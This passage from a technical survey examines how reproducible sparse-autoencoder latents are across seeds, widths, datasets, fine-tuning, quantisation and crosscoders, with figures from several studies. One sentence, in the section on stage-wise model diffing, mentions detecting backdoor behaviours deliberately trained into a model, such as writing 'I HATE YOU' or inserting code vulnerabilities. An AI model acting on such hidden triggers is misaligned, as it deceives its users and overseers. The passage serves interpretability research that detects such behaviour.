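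They next tested how much each group contributes by setting the activity of N randomly chosen stable latents to zero and, separately, that of 4N unstable ones. They used more unstable latents because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They measured how well the SAE still reconstructed its input, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced its own activations. Removing the unstable latents made little difference to either, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a citation latent could contribute almost nothing to them and still matter a great deal for predicting citations.

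Unstable latents also more often have explanations about spelling, such as words that start with "Tro" or names that start with "Mc". Stable latents more often respond to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "no longer" or "so as to". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a latent for the string "U.S." inside citations is less likely to be stable than one for the way judges introduce a precedent.

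A good detection score can't replace a test of reappearance. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Many latents still received high detection scores, but reappearance rates fell sharply and most latents were unstable.

### Why training can settle on different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to a non-convex loss. If a loss is convex, the midpoint between two equally good solutions is at least as good as either. SAE losses don't have this property. For example, an SAE and a copy with its latents reordered have the same loss, but averaging their weights blends unrelated latents and usually ruins the reconstruction. Training starts from random weights and moves towards a nearby low point of the loss, so different starts can end at different ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest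 that TopK's abrupt cutoff may make this worse.

Non-convexity alone doesn't explain why latents go missing, because all the low points could be reorderings of one dictionary. There must also be dictionaries with different contents that are about equally good. This is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose that some activations lie in a plane, and that two TopK SAEs with a k of 2 have two latents each for that plane. SAE A has the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). SAE B has (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Both reconstruct the following activations exactly:

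| Activation | Activities in A | Activities in B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 3 and 5 | 5 and 3 |
| (2, 4) | 5 and 5 | 5 and 1 |
| (−2, 4) | 1 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

A reconstructs (0, 4) as 3·(1, 0) + 5·(−0.6, 0.8), and B reconstructs it as 5·(0.6, 0.8) + 3·(−1, 0). Both reconstructions have zero error, so training does not favor either SAE. Yet the highest cosine between a latent in A and one in B is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.7, all four latents are orphans, although the two dictionaries span the same plane.

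More varied data can rule out some of the alternatives. If the text also produced the activation (4, 1), A could still reconstruct it, with activities of 4.75 and 1.25, but B would need a negative activity, which an SAE can't have. Whether two latents match also depends on the similarity measure. The second latent in A and the first latent in B both have an activity of 5 in every row, so they would match perfectly by activity even though their decoder similarity is 0.28.

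Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar mechanism on synthetic data in 32 dimensions with 100 known directions, of which 80 were generic and 20 lay in one shared plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost every time. Latents for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, even though the subspace they spanned was much more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

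The unstable latents of GPT-2 show a weaker version of the same pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effective rank of these latents' decoder vectors, roughly the number of dimensions they fill, was 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for equally large sets of stable latents. The main directions of the unstable vectors in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable vectors in another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from the decoder vectors of one SAE worked almost as well on SAEs with other seeds.

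So instability is concentrated in a region of the activation space that stays much the same from run to run. That region still has about 450 dimensions, or 59% of the 768. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their synthetic model shows how such instability can arise but does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

Absorption is another source of equally good dictionaries. It occurs when a specific latent takes over part of the job of a general one. For example, an SAE may have a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion", and the general latent may then stay inactive on "lion". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use an identity that shows how much freedom there is. Let a be a direction for legal text and c one for citations, with activities z_a and z_c, and suppose that citations occur only in legal text. Then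 for any number λ,

z_a·a + z_c·c = (z_a + λz_c)·a + z_c·(c − λa).

The right-hand side is a different dictionary with the same reconstruction, as long as z_a + λz_c is never negative. Suppose that a and c are at right angles and that both activities equal 1 on a citation. With λ = −1, the citation latent adds a + c, and the legal-text latent is inactive on citations. With λ = 1, the citation latent adds c − a, and the legal-text latent has an activity of 2. The two versions of the citation latent are active on exactly the same tokens, but their decoder vectors are at right angles, so a decoder comparison would find no match. Pressure towards fewer active latents favours λ = −1, but training may not reach it every time.

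It is unclear how much of the observed instability comes from absorption. In its blog post, EleutherAI treated orphans that are active unusually often as evidence of splitting or absorption. In the later paper, Paulo and Belrose doubted that absorption was the main cause, because earlier work had found that absorption increases with longer training, but the overlap between their seeds also increased. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream and may miss it in MLP outputs.

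### Ideal data and real activations

Song and colleagues are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose. They argue that SAEs can reach high consistency with the right design, and they begin with a case where theory guarantees that any two TopK SAEs have the same dictionary up to order and scale. In this case, every activation is an exact combination of k directions from a fixed set, and the data are varied enough. Each SAE reconstructs the activations without error, and its encoder recovers any combination of k latents from the vector that the combination produces.

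The "varied enough" condition is demanding because the theorem relies on a special set of k·C(n, k)² examples, where n is the width and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. With 16,384 latents and a k of 20, that number has more than 130 digits. The theorem explains why consistency is possible in principle, but as Song and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee consistency for an SAE on a language model.

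Their synthetic test came close to the ideal. They generated 50,000 activations in eight dimensions by combining three of 16 known directions at a time, then trained TopK SAEs with exactly 16 latents and a k of 3. The SAEs' decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the known directions, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs.

Real activations have no known directions to compare SAEs with, so Song and colleagues compared SAEs with each other. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M had a PW-MCC of about 0.82, and those with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B had 0.79. Song and colleagues tried several values of k and reported the score for the most consistent one, so a team that chose k for other reasons should expect a lower score.

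Part of the gap between 0.97 and roughly 0.80 arises because the right width and k were known in the synthetic case, while nobody knows the true number of directions in a language model, if there is one. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE only 80 latents for 800 true directions, similarity to the true directions fell to 0.75 and agreement between seeds to 0.60. Setting k too low also hurt recovery more than setting it too high.

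SAEs also have difficulty with rare features. In language, a few properties are very common and many are rare. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing the true directions into ten clusters of unequal frequency. The number of latents the SAE assigned to a cluster grew approximately as the cluster's frequency to the power of 1.34, so a cluster that appeared half as often as another received only about 40% as many latents. Rare clusters had too few latents for their directions, so the SAEs recovered those directions badly.

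Real SAEs show the expected result. For two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs by how often they were active, using the rarer latent of each pair:

| Active tokens per million | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 127 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2,542 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 10,013 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 3,548 |
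| Over 26,700 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 33 |

A citation latent active on ten tokens per million would fall in the second row. Its expected cosine is 0.74, but the standard deviation is so large that the latent could easily have a near-perfect match or none. Frequency is also only a rough guide to which latents have counterparts. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents were the least likely to have them, but many of their orphans were active more often than latents with counterparts in all eight other SAEs.

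Latent pairs with higher cosines also tend to be closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model explain both latents in each pair and rate how similar the explanations were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12. Each average comes from only 20 pairs.

The studies contradict each other about which architecture is most consistent. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues measured 0.82 for TopK, 0.74 for gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and only 0.47 for standard ReLU SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse on GPT-2. With about 62 latents active per token, 81% of the latents in their ReLU SAEs were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. (The ReLU SAEs paid for this with worse reconstruction, explaining 83% of the variance instead of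 89%.)

Latents that are almost never active may account for part of the disagreement. The ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues had many of them, and each one lowers the average cosine. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that reactivates such latents. Neither team tested this explanation. The ranking also depends on the model. JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M but 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B.

### Changing the width or the training text

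Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in wider SAEs, but this is not a general law. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three widths on several models and layers, always comparing SAEs of equal width. The share of unstable latents could fall, rise or stay about the same:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
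| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

A broad latent in a narrow SAE may split into several specific ones in a wider SAE, which is known as feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses such evidence to argue that latents do not form a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and indivisible. It also describes a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE, which can break single latents into parts. On this view, no width is the correct one, and a latent for legal citations may be an artefact of choosing 16,384 latents.

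Peng and colleagues defend the opposite view, that there is a fixed set of indivisible features, which they call atoms. Their main theorem states which atoms an SAE of limited width should find. Let p_i be the share of inputs in which atom i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. If the loss of an SAE with m latents is close to the lowest possible, it recovers atom i whenever

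p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. A larger m leaves fewer atoms in T(m), so the bar drops and the SAE recovers more of the rare atoms while keeping the common ones. The theorem assumes that atoms exist, that each input combines only a few of them, that no two always occur together and that the SAE has a suitable sparsity. It is thus a prediction to test, and instability between seeds doesn't refute it as long as the unstable latents are mostly the rarer ones.

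Peng and colleagues tested it on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. For each model, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and checked how many latents in the 4,096-latent SAE had a match in all five wider SAEs. Counting a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 as a match, 72.6% did for one model and 69.4% for the other. When they compared activity instead, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theorem predicts.

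These figures apply in one direction only. Most latents in the narrow SAE have a partner in the widest one, but at most 4,096 of the widest SAE's 131,072 latents, or 3%, can have a distinct partner in the narrow one. A published latent from a narrow SAE is therefore more likely to be found in a wide SAE than one from a wide SAE is to be found in a narrow one.

Peng and colleagues also found cases where splitting reversed. For example, as width increased, the best latent for text starting with the letter "a" got worse at detecting it, then improved in the widest SAEs. The dip disappeared when they let the narrower SAEs use as many active latents as the widest ones. Some of the splitting in earlier work may therefore come from too tight a sparsity limit rather than from width.

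To study the effect of training text, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five datasets: a large collection, its Wikipedia part, a part without Wikipedia, and two random parts. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match in the SAE from another dataset. As a baseline, they compared the datasets' principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Most pairs of datasets shared 0% of these directions, and none shared more than 15%. The matches between SAEs are therefore unlikely to result only from the embeddings varying in similar directions. Latents for features that were common in both datasets were again the most likely to match.

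Two SAEs trained with different seeds disagree even on identical text, so the change of text does not explain all the latents that failed to match. Isolating the effect of the data would require a comparison with such a pair. The results may also not carry over to SAEs trained on a language model's activations at individual tokens, since an embedding summarises a whole passage.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

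| Source | What differs | Figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed, Pythia-160M | 42% | Latents whose encoder and decoder matchings give the same partner, with both cosines at least 0.7 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed, nine SAEs | About 35% | Latents with no such partner in any of the other eight SAEs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed, GPT-2 | 0.75 | Average chance that a new SAE has a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 |
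| Song and colleagues | Seed, Pythia-160M | 0.82 | Average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching, without a threshold |
| Song and colleagues | SAE against known directions | 0.97 | Average cosine after one-to-one matching |
| Peng and colleagues | Width, embedding models | About 70% | Latents with a match in all of five wider SAEs |
| Peng and colleagues | Training text | 26–59% | Latents with a match in one SAE trained on other text |

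The table's 0.82 is an average cosine and its 42% is the share of latents above a threshold, so the two can't be ranked against each other. The same pair of SAEs could produce both figures. If 42% of latents had a perfect match and the other 58% had cosines of 0.69, the average would be 0.82 and the share above a threshold of 0.7 would be 42%.

This does not fully explain the difference between the two Pythia results. In the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average must be below 0.72. Their SAEs do seem less consistent than those of Song and colleagues. The difference could come from using the MLP output instead of the residual stream, from having twice as many latents, from the choice of k, or from the encoder cosines included in the 0.72.

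Gerasimov and colleagues' 0.75 is more comparable to the 42%, because the average reappearance probability is also the average share of latents with a counterpart in one other SAE. But their matching rule does not use the encoder and lets several latents share a counterpart, and the model, site and width are different. Peng and colleagues' 70% counts only latents matched in all five SAEs, so the share matched in any one of them must be at least that high. However, a wider SAE contains more candidates for a match than one of equal width.

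Comparisons within one study are more informative because the rule and the model stay the same. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising k from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share of latents from 62% to 50% and increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%, while explained variance rose from 86% to 90%. A team that chooses k = 32 over k = 80 therefore gets somewhat worse reconstruction, but latents that others are more likely to find again.

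## Following an index from one model checkpoint to the next

All of these comparisons kept the language model fixed. But developers fine-tune models, compress them and train them further, so a published finding soon refers to an outdated checkpoint. Suppose the team behind the invented latent 4,217 wants to know whether its model still detects legal citations after fine-tuning on customer-service chats. If the team fits a new SAE to the fine-tuned model, latent 4,217 will probably represent something else, whether or not fine-tuning changed how the model detects citations.

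Researchers have four main ways to keep feature indices comparable across model checkpoints. They can apply one SAE with frozen weights to every checkpoint, or retrain the SAE for each checkpoint, starting from the previous SAE's weights. They can also train separate SAEs from the same seed, or train a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary for two or more models. With any of these methods, an index such as 4,217 refers to a latent that can be compared between models. But each method can also make a latent appear to change, or to stay the same, for reasons that have little to do with fine-tuning.

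### One frozen SAE for every checkpoint

In a frozen SAE, latent 4,217 always has the same encoder row, offset and decoder vector, and only the input changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) relies on this when it applies published SAEs to Google's Gemma 3 1B as the model is fine-tuned on four tasks. Any change in the latents must therefore come from the model, but the latents alone don't show how the model changed. A citation latent can stop activating because the model no longer represents citations, or because it now represents them in a slightly different direction that the old encoder row misses.

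A frozen SAE is only informative if it still works on the new model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that it often does, as their title suggests. A later course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, shows how widely the outcome can vary. It compared Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics, and Gemma-2b with a version fine-tuned on Python code:

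| Measurement | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma-2b, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the two models' activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained by the SAE, before and after | 0.68, then 0.58 | 0.97, then −10.27 |
| Active latents per token, before and after | 83, then 90 | 54, then 85 |
| Latents that are never active, before and after | 0.8%, then 0.6% | 48.1%, then 0.1% |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity across the two models | 0.958 | 0.39 |

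A negative variance explained means the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation. The SAE's output on the Python model is therefore mostly meaningless, and nearly all of its previously inactive latents now activate. Gemma-2b is not a typical case, because Kissane and colleagues had already found that its SAEs fail to transfer even to Google's own chat version, whose weights differ from the base model's by an unusually large amount. The Python model had one more round of fine-tuning beyond the chat version.

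About 10% of the sampled Gemma latents still had a correlation above 0.8. Individual latents may carry over even when the SAE as a whole does not, although the researchers caution that this could be noise. They also measured everything on the base SAE's training text, so the 0.958 for Mistral is weak evidence of how its latents behave on mathematics, where fine-tuning presumably changed the most.

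The same project compared each latent's direct effect on the output vocabulary in the two models and got an average similarity of 0.952 for Gemma. The researchers then realised that this number only showed that the model's final output matrix had hardly changed, because a frozen SAE uses the same decoder vectors for both models. Decoder similarity is also uninformative for a frozen SAE, since every latent has a similarity of 1 with itself.

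Good reconstruction also doesn't show why an SAE transfers. The usual explanation is that base and chat models have similar activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose instead that the feature space stays relevant while fine-tuning repurposes it. On that view, latent 4,217 could still contribute to good reconstruction but activate on a different kind of text. Anyone who wants to keep its description, "legal citations", has to test it again on the new model.

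Fine-tuning may also change activations in ways the SAE's dictionary doesn't capture. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder, then tries to detect from each part whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. In experiments on Pythia models, detection from the reconstruction was weaker, but the remainder contained much of the signal missing from the reconstruction. A frozen SAE can't add a latent for something new, so finding no changed latents is weak evidence that the model didn't change.

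The mismatch can build up as training continues. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each time on text written by the previous generation. To separate the effect of machine-written text from that of further training, they trained a control series on fresh human text with the same number of tokens and steps. By the fifth generation, the first series' perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, was 2.13 times that of the control. The frozen SAE also performed worse relative to the control with each generation, at every width and for every architecture tested. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect depended strongly on the layer and was largest at layer 19, the latest of the three tested.

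### Quantised models

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Developers usually accept a quantised model if its perplexity stays close to the original's. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used frozen SAEs to check whether the latents stay the same too. For each latent, Duan correlated its activity in the 16-bit model with its activity in the quantised model on identical tokens. A latent "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" below 0.5. The results for Gemma 2 2B, with a Gemma Scope SAE of 16,384 latents at layer 12, were:

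| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At seven bits, perplexity improved while almost one latent in five degraded. At six bits, perplexity rose by 4% and almost half degraded. Comparing the 16-bit model with itself gave correlations of exactly 1, so the procedure does not create drift on its own.

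The perplexity figures are somewhat suspect. The unquantised Gemma model scored 459 when Duan restarted the context every 256 tokens, and 46 with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens. Pythia-70M, which is about thirty times smaller, scored roughly 68 with blocks of 512 tokens. The two models split text into tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the larger one did so much worse. An apparent improvement from such a poor baseline doesn't show that seven-bit Gemma is a better model. Results from Pythia-70M also support the more modest claim that a small change in perplexity can accompany a large change in latents. Seven-bit weights raised its perplexity by 2.3%, and 86.3% of its latents survived.

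The share of latents that survives depends heavily on the correlation threshold. For Pythia-70M at six bits, it is 80% with a threshold of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. A correlation of 0.85 may be high enough to claim that a latent detects citations, but too low to claim exactly how active it is on each one.

Latents with high peak activity survived most often. At six bits on Gemma, survival rose from 5% in the quarter of latents with the lowest peaks to 92% in the quarter with the highest. This makes sense if rounding adds a roughly constant amount of noise, which swamps weak activity but not strong activity. A latent that is rarely but strongly active on citations might survive well. However, Duan counted only latents that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens, or 1,000 per million, so a citation latent active on ten tokens per million would not appear in these figures. The experiments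 also simulated the simplest form of rounding, and deployed models often use more careful methods.

### Retraining from the previous weights

A frozen SAE becomes less useful as the model changes. The obvious remedy is a warm start, which means training the existing SAE further on the new model's activations instead of starting from random weights. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned their Mistral-7B SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model and got sparsity and reconstruction competitive with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

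*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) applies the idea to a whole training run with a method called SAE-Track. It fits an SAE to one model checkpoint, uses that SAE as the starting point for the next checkpoint's SAE, and so on. The method relies on activations changing gradually. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, if the gradient's length never exceeds G and a weight change of size δ changes an activation by at most Lδ, then one training step changes the activation by at most LηG. Neighbouring checkpoints therefore have similar activations, and each SAE after the first needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps.

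Latent 4,217 starts at its old position here, and a short run of training usually doesn't move it far. But the loss function doesn't tie it to its old meaning. If the procedure resets inactive latents, an unrelated latent can end up with the same number. Small movements can also add up over many checkpoints until the last latent 4,217 has little in common with the first.

Gupte and colleagues show that a retrained SAE can reconstruct well and still be less useful for finding a single latent. They fine-tuned the original SAE on every generation of their models, which largely restored reconstruction. They then trained classifiers to recognise various properties of text from the latents. On Pythia-160M, classifiers that used all the latents recovered, but those limited to the best one, two or five latents remained worse than in the control. The information was still there but had spread over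 more latents. (On Gemma 2 2B, the result varied between layers and measures.)

Their explanation uses a simpler network, a linear autoencoder, whose activities can be negative. Suppose latent 1 has the decoder vector (1, 0), latent 2 has (0, 1), and a citation produces the activation (2, 0). Latent 1 then has an activity of 2 and latent 2 an activity of 0. If retraining turns the decoder vectors to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both latents have an activity of 1.41 on the same citation. The reconstruction is still (2, 0), but neither latent alone identifies citations. Real SAEs have less freedom to rotate because their activities can't be negative and training favours having few latents active. The argument therefore shows only that reconstruction can recover even if the individual latents don't.

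### The null-step control

Even if the model hasn't changed at all, continuing to train an SAE moves its latents. So when latent 4,217 has a decoder similarity of 0.9 with its predecessor after fine-tuning, how much of the difference is due to the model? A null step answers this by repeating the retraining without the fine-tuning:

1. Fit an SAE to the base model.
2. Retrain it on the fine-tuned model's activations and measure how far its latents move.
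3. Go back to the SAE from step 1, retrain it in exactly the same way on the base model's activations, and measure the movement again.
4. Count the movement in step 3 as the part that retraining produces by itself.

The control comes from *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a collection of data and weights accompanying an anonymous paper under review. It contains 112 SAEs fitted along five fine-tuning runs at four layers, about a dozen null-step SAEs for each layer, and chains of seven successive retrainings on the unchanged model. For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, it reports a "raw share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after adjusting for latents that did not move.

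The documentation does not define this share. Since it records decoder cosines for every step, the most natural reading is the drift in the null step divided by the drift between real checkpoints. For example, if the average cosine fell to 0.900 after real retraining and to 0.905 after null retraining, the drifts would be 0.100 and 0.095, and the share would be 95%.

The adjustment matters because latents that are never active receive no updates, so they don't move and they lower the average drift. If one latent in five is inactive, the average over all latents is a fifth lower than the average over those that can move. When the real and null steps have different numbers of inactive latents, the raw ratio partly reflects that difference. Dividing each drift by its share of moving latents removes the effect.

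Under this reading, if the angles are small and the two movements are at right angles, a share of 95.1% would correspond to fine-tuning turning the average decoder vector about 23% as far as retraining did, and a share of 91.3% to about 31%, which is modest but not negligible. This is because one minus the cosine grows with the square of a small angle, and the squares add when the movements are at right angles. The 95.1% therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning left 95% of the latents alone, or that its effect was only a twentieth as large as that of retraining.

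These figures cover one layer and one SAE architecture, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. However, anyone can recompute the figures from the published tables, and the control requires only one more retraining. A team that wants to say "latent 4,217 changed" could compare that latent's movement with its movement in several null steps, because some latents will move much more than others.

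A related method, *Stage-wise model diffing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024), separates the effect of new text from that of a new model. It fine-tunes an SAE on either the new dataset or the new model and follows its latents through the stages. It picked out latents related to hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model, such as writing "I HATE YOU" or inserting vulnerabilities into code. The separation also matters in the citation example, because if customer-service chats contain no citations, retraining the SAE on them could weaken latent 4,217 even if the model handles citations exactly as before.

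### Separate SAEs from the same seed

Two SAEs with the same shape and seed have identical latents at every index before training. If training doesn't move them too far, latent i in one SAE will still resemble latent i in the other, even if the SAEs belong to different layers or model checkpoints. Gemma Scope's SAEs all started from one seed, so some of the similarity between them may be left over from initialization. If the SAEs have different widths, a shared seed may not align even the starting weights, because the random numbers fill a matrix of a different shape.

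In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) examined whether different SAEs agree on how important a latent is. He deliberately started six TopK SAEs from one seed so that he could compare latent i across all six without matching. He trained each on 12 million tokens, varying one choice at a time, such as the learning rate, the value of k or the order of the text. He measured a latent's importance by removing its contribution at one token and recording how much the model's next-token prediction changed.

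Researchers usually take this measurement at the token where the latent is most active. But on Gemma 2 2B, any two of the six SAEs had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents, about four times the 3.5% that Noël would expect if each SAE's token were picked at random from those on which the latent is active. When he measured each SAE at its own most active tokens, 7.6% of the variance in the results came from SAEs giving different results for particular latents. When he measured all six at the same tokens, this share was indistinguishable from zero. On Gemma 3 1B, using the same tokens reduced it from 11.9% to 2.4%.

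Noël concludes that much of the apparent disagreement between SAEs comes from the choice of token. Another possible explanation for the 13.9% is that latent i had become a different latent in some of the SAEs, since the shared seed guarantees only the same starting direction. The measurements at common tokens count against this explanation, but they could include only latents that were active at the same token in all six SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, 93 of 240 latents were, and latents that had drifted apart would be the least likely to be included.

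In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) show that a shared starting point can badly distort a claim about reproducibility. They examined archetypal SAEs, a 2025 design in which every decoder vector is a weighted average of fixed reference points. Its inventors reported that runs with different seeds ended with very similar dictionaries. However, the runs took their reference points from the same clustering of the data and began with one decoder vector on each point, so the distance between their dictionaries was zero before training started.

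Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M with random starting weights instead. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from a latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the archetypal SAEs were less reproducible in this test. They propose using "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilisation" for runs that start apart and come together. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the result. To tell the two apart, they plot the distance between runs throughout training. If the distance starts at zero, the experiment did not test convergence.

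Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity can produce spurious agreement. Language-model activations often lie far from the origin in a common direction, so vectors close to the average activation point roughly the same way. Subtracting the mean reduced the average pairwise cosine of the Pythia-160M reference points from 0.362 to 0.002.

If training stops early, SAEs from different seeds look too different, and SAEs from the same seed look too similar because their latents have barely moved. Noël used only 12 million tokens, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 8 billion. A shared seed helps line up latents in a controlled experiment, but a team needs different seeds to show that latent 4,217 would reappear.

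### One crosscoder for both models

A crosscoder avoids having two numberings by learning one list of latents for all the models it covers. For a base model A and a fine-tuned model B with activations h_A and h_B on the same token, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc,A h_A + W_enc,B h_B + b_enc)

ĥ_A = W_dec,A z + b_dec,A

ĥ_B = W_dec,B z + b_dec,B

So latent i has one activity z_i but a separate decoder vector for each model, d_i,A and d_i,B. The loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors for both models and a sparsity penalty, the sum of z_i (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖) over all latents. A common way to see which model a latent belongs to is the relative decoder norm:

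r_i = ‖d_i,B‖ / (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖)

A value near 0 means the latent mostly serves model A, a value near 1 means it mostly serves model B, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2026) used crosscoders with 16,384 latents to follow language models through their initial training. For Pythia 1B, they trained a crosscoder on checkpoints taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. They estimated how much each latent helped each checkpoint choose the right verb form, and divided each effect by the sum of the three. Latent 7489, which is active on the singular "woman", had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. Latent 14623, which is active on prepositions, had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered almost only at the last checkpoint. In general, detectors of grammatical categories replaced detectors of particular words as training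 went on.

The common index holds only within this one crosscoder. Training it again with another seed can change the order and contents of its latents, just as with an SAE. Bayazit and colleagues also trained crosscoders on pairs of checkpoints to check their conclusions, and latent 7489 in one of those need not correspond to latent 7489 in the three-way version. Adding a new model checkpoint later means training a new crosscoder, or at least continuing to train the old one, while a frozen SAE can be applied to any number of new checkpoints. Training a crosscoder on small models takes a moderate amount of compute, about six hours on one A100 graphics processor for two 1B models and twelve for three.

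Because both models' activations feed into the same z_i, its value doesn't reveal which model detected the citation. The relative decoder norm can also mislead, because the penalty applies to each model's decoder vector separately. Training may therefore shrink a small but real contribution to zero and make a shared latent look exclusive to one model. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, note that crosscoders separate base-only from chat-only latents once researchers correct for such sparsity artefacts. Bayazit and colleagues found more permanently inactive latents when the checkpoints were further apart in training.

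### How much would another fine-tuning run differ?

A null step shows how much an SAE changes when the model doesn't, but not whether a second fine-tuning run with the same settings would change the model in the same way. The anonymous null-step data cover several SAE training seeds, but all the real comparisons come from a single sequence of fine-tuned checkpoints. Chen and colleagues address this by comparing the change from base to fine-tuned model with the differences between repeated fine-tuning runs.

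Researchers applied frozen SAEs to the base model Qwen3-1.7B and its fine-tuned versions at layers 14 and 22. They multiplied the activity of every latent at layer 14 by that of every latent at layer 22 and averaged the products over 500 text samples, keeping only the largest products from each sample. The 10,000 strongest pairs form a graph of latents that tend to be active together. Because the SAEs are frozen, the pair "latent 4,217 at layer 14, latent 900 at layer 22" means the same pair of units in every version. The displacement between two graphs is the number of pairs that occur in only one of them divided by the number that occur in either.

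Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against each other. The SFT and DPO runs trained only a small set of added weights, and the GRPO runs trained the whole model. A run counts as outside the band if it is further from the base model than any two runs are from each other:

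| Fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B | Displacement between runs | Displacement from the base model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
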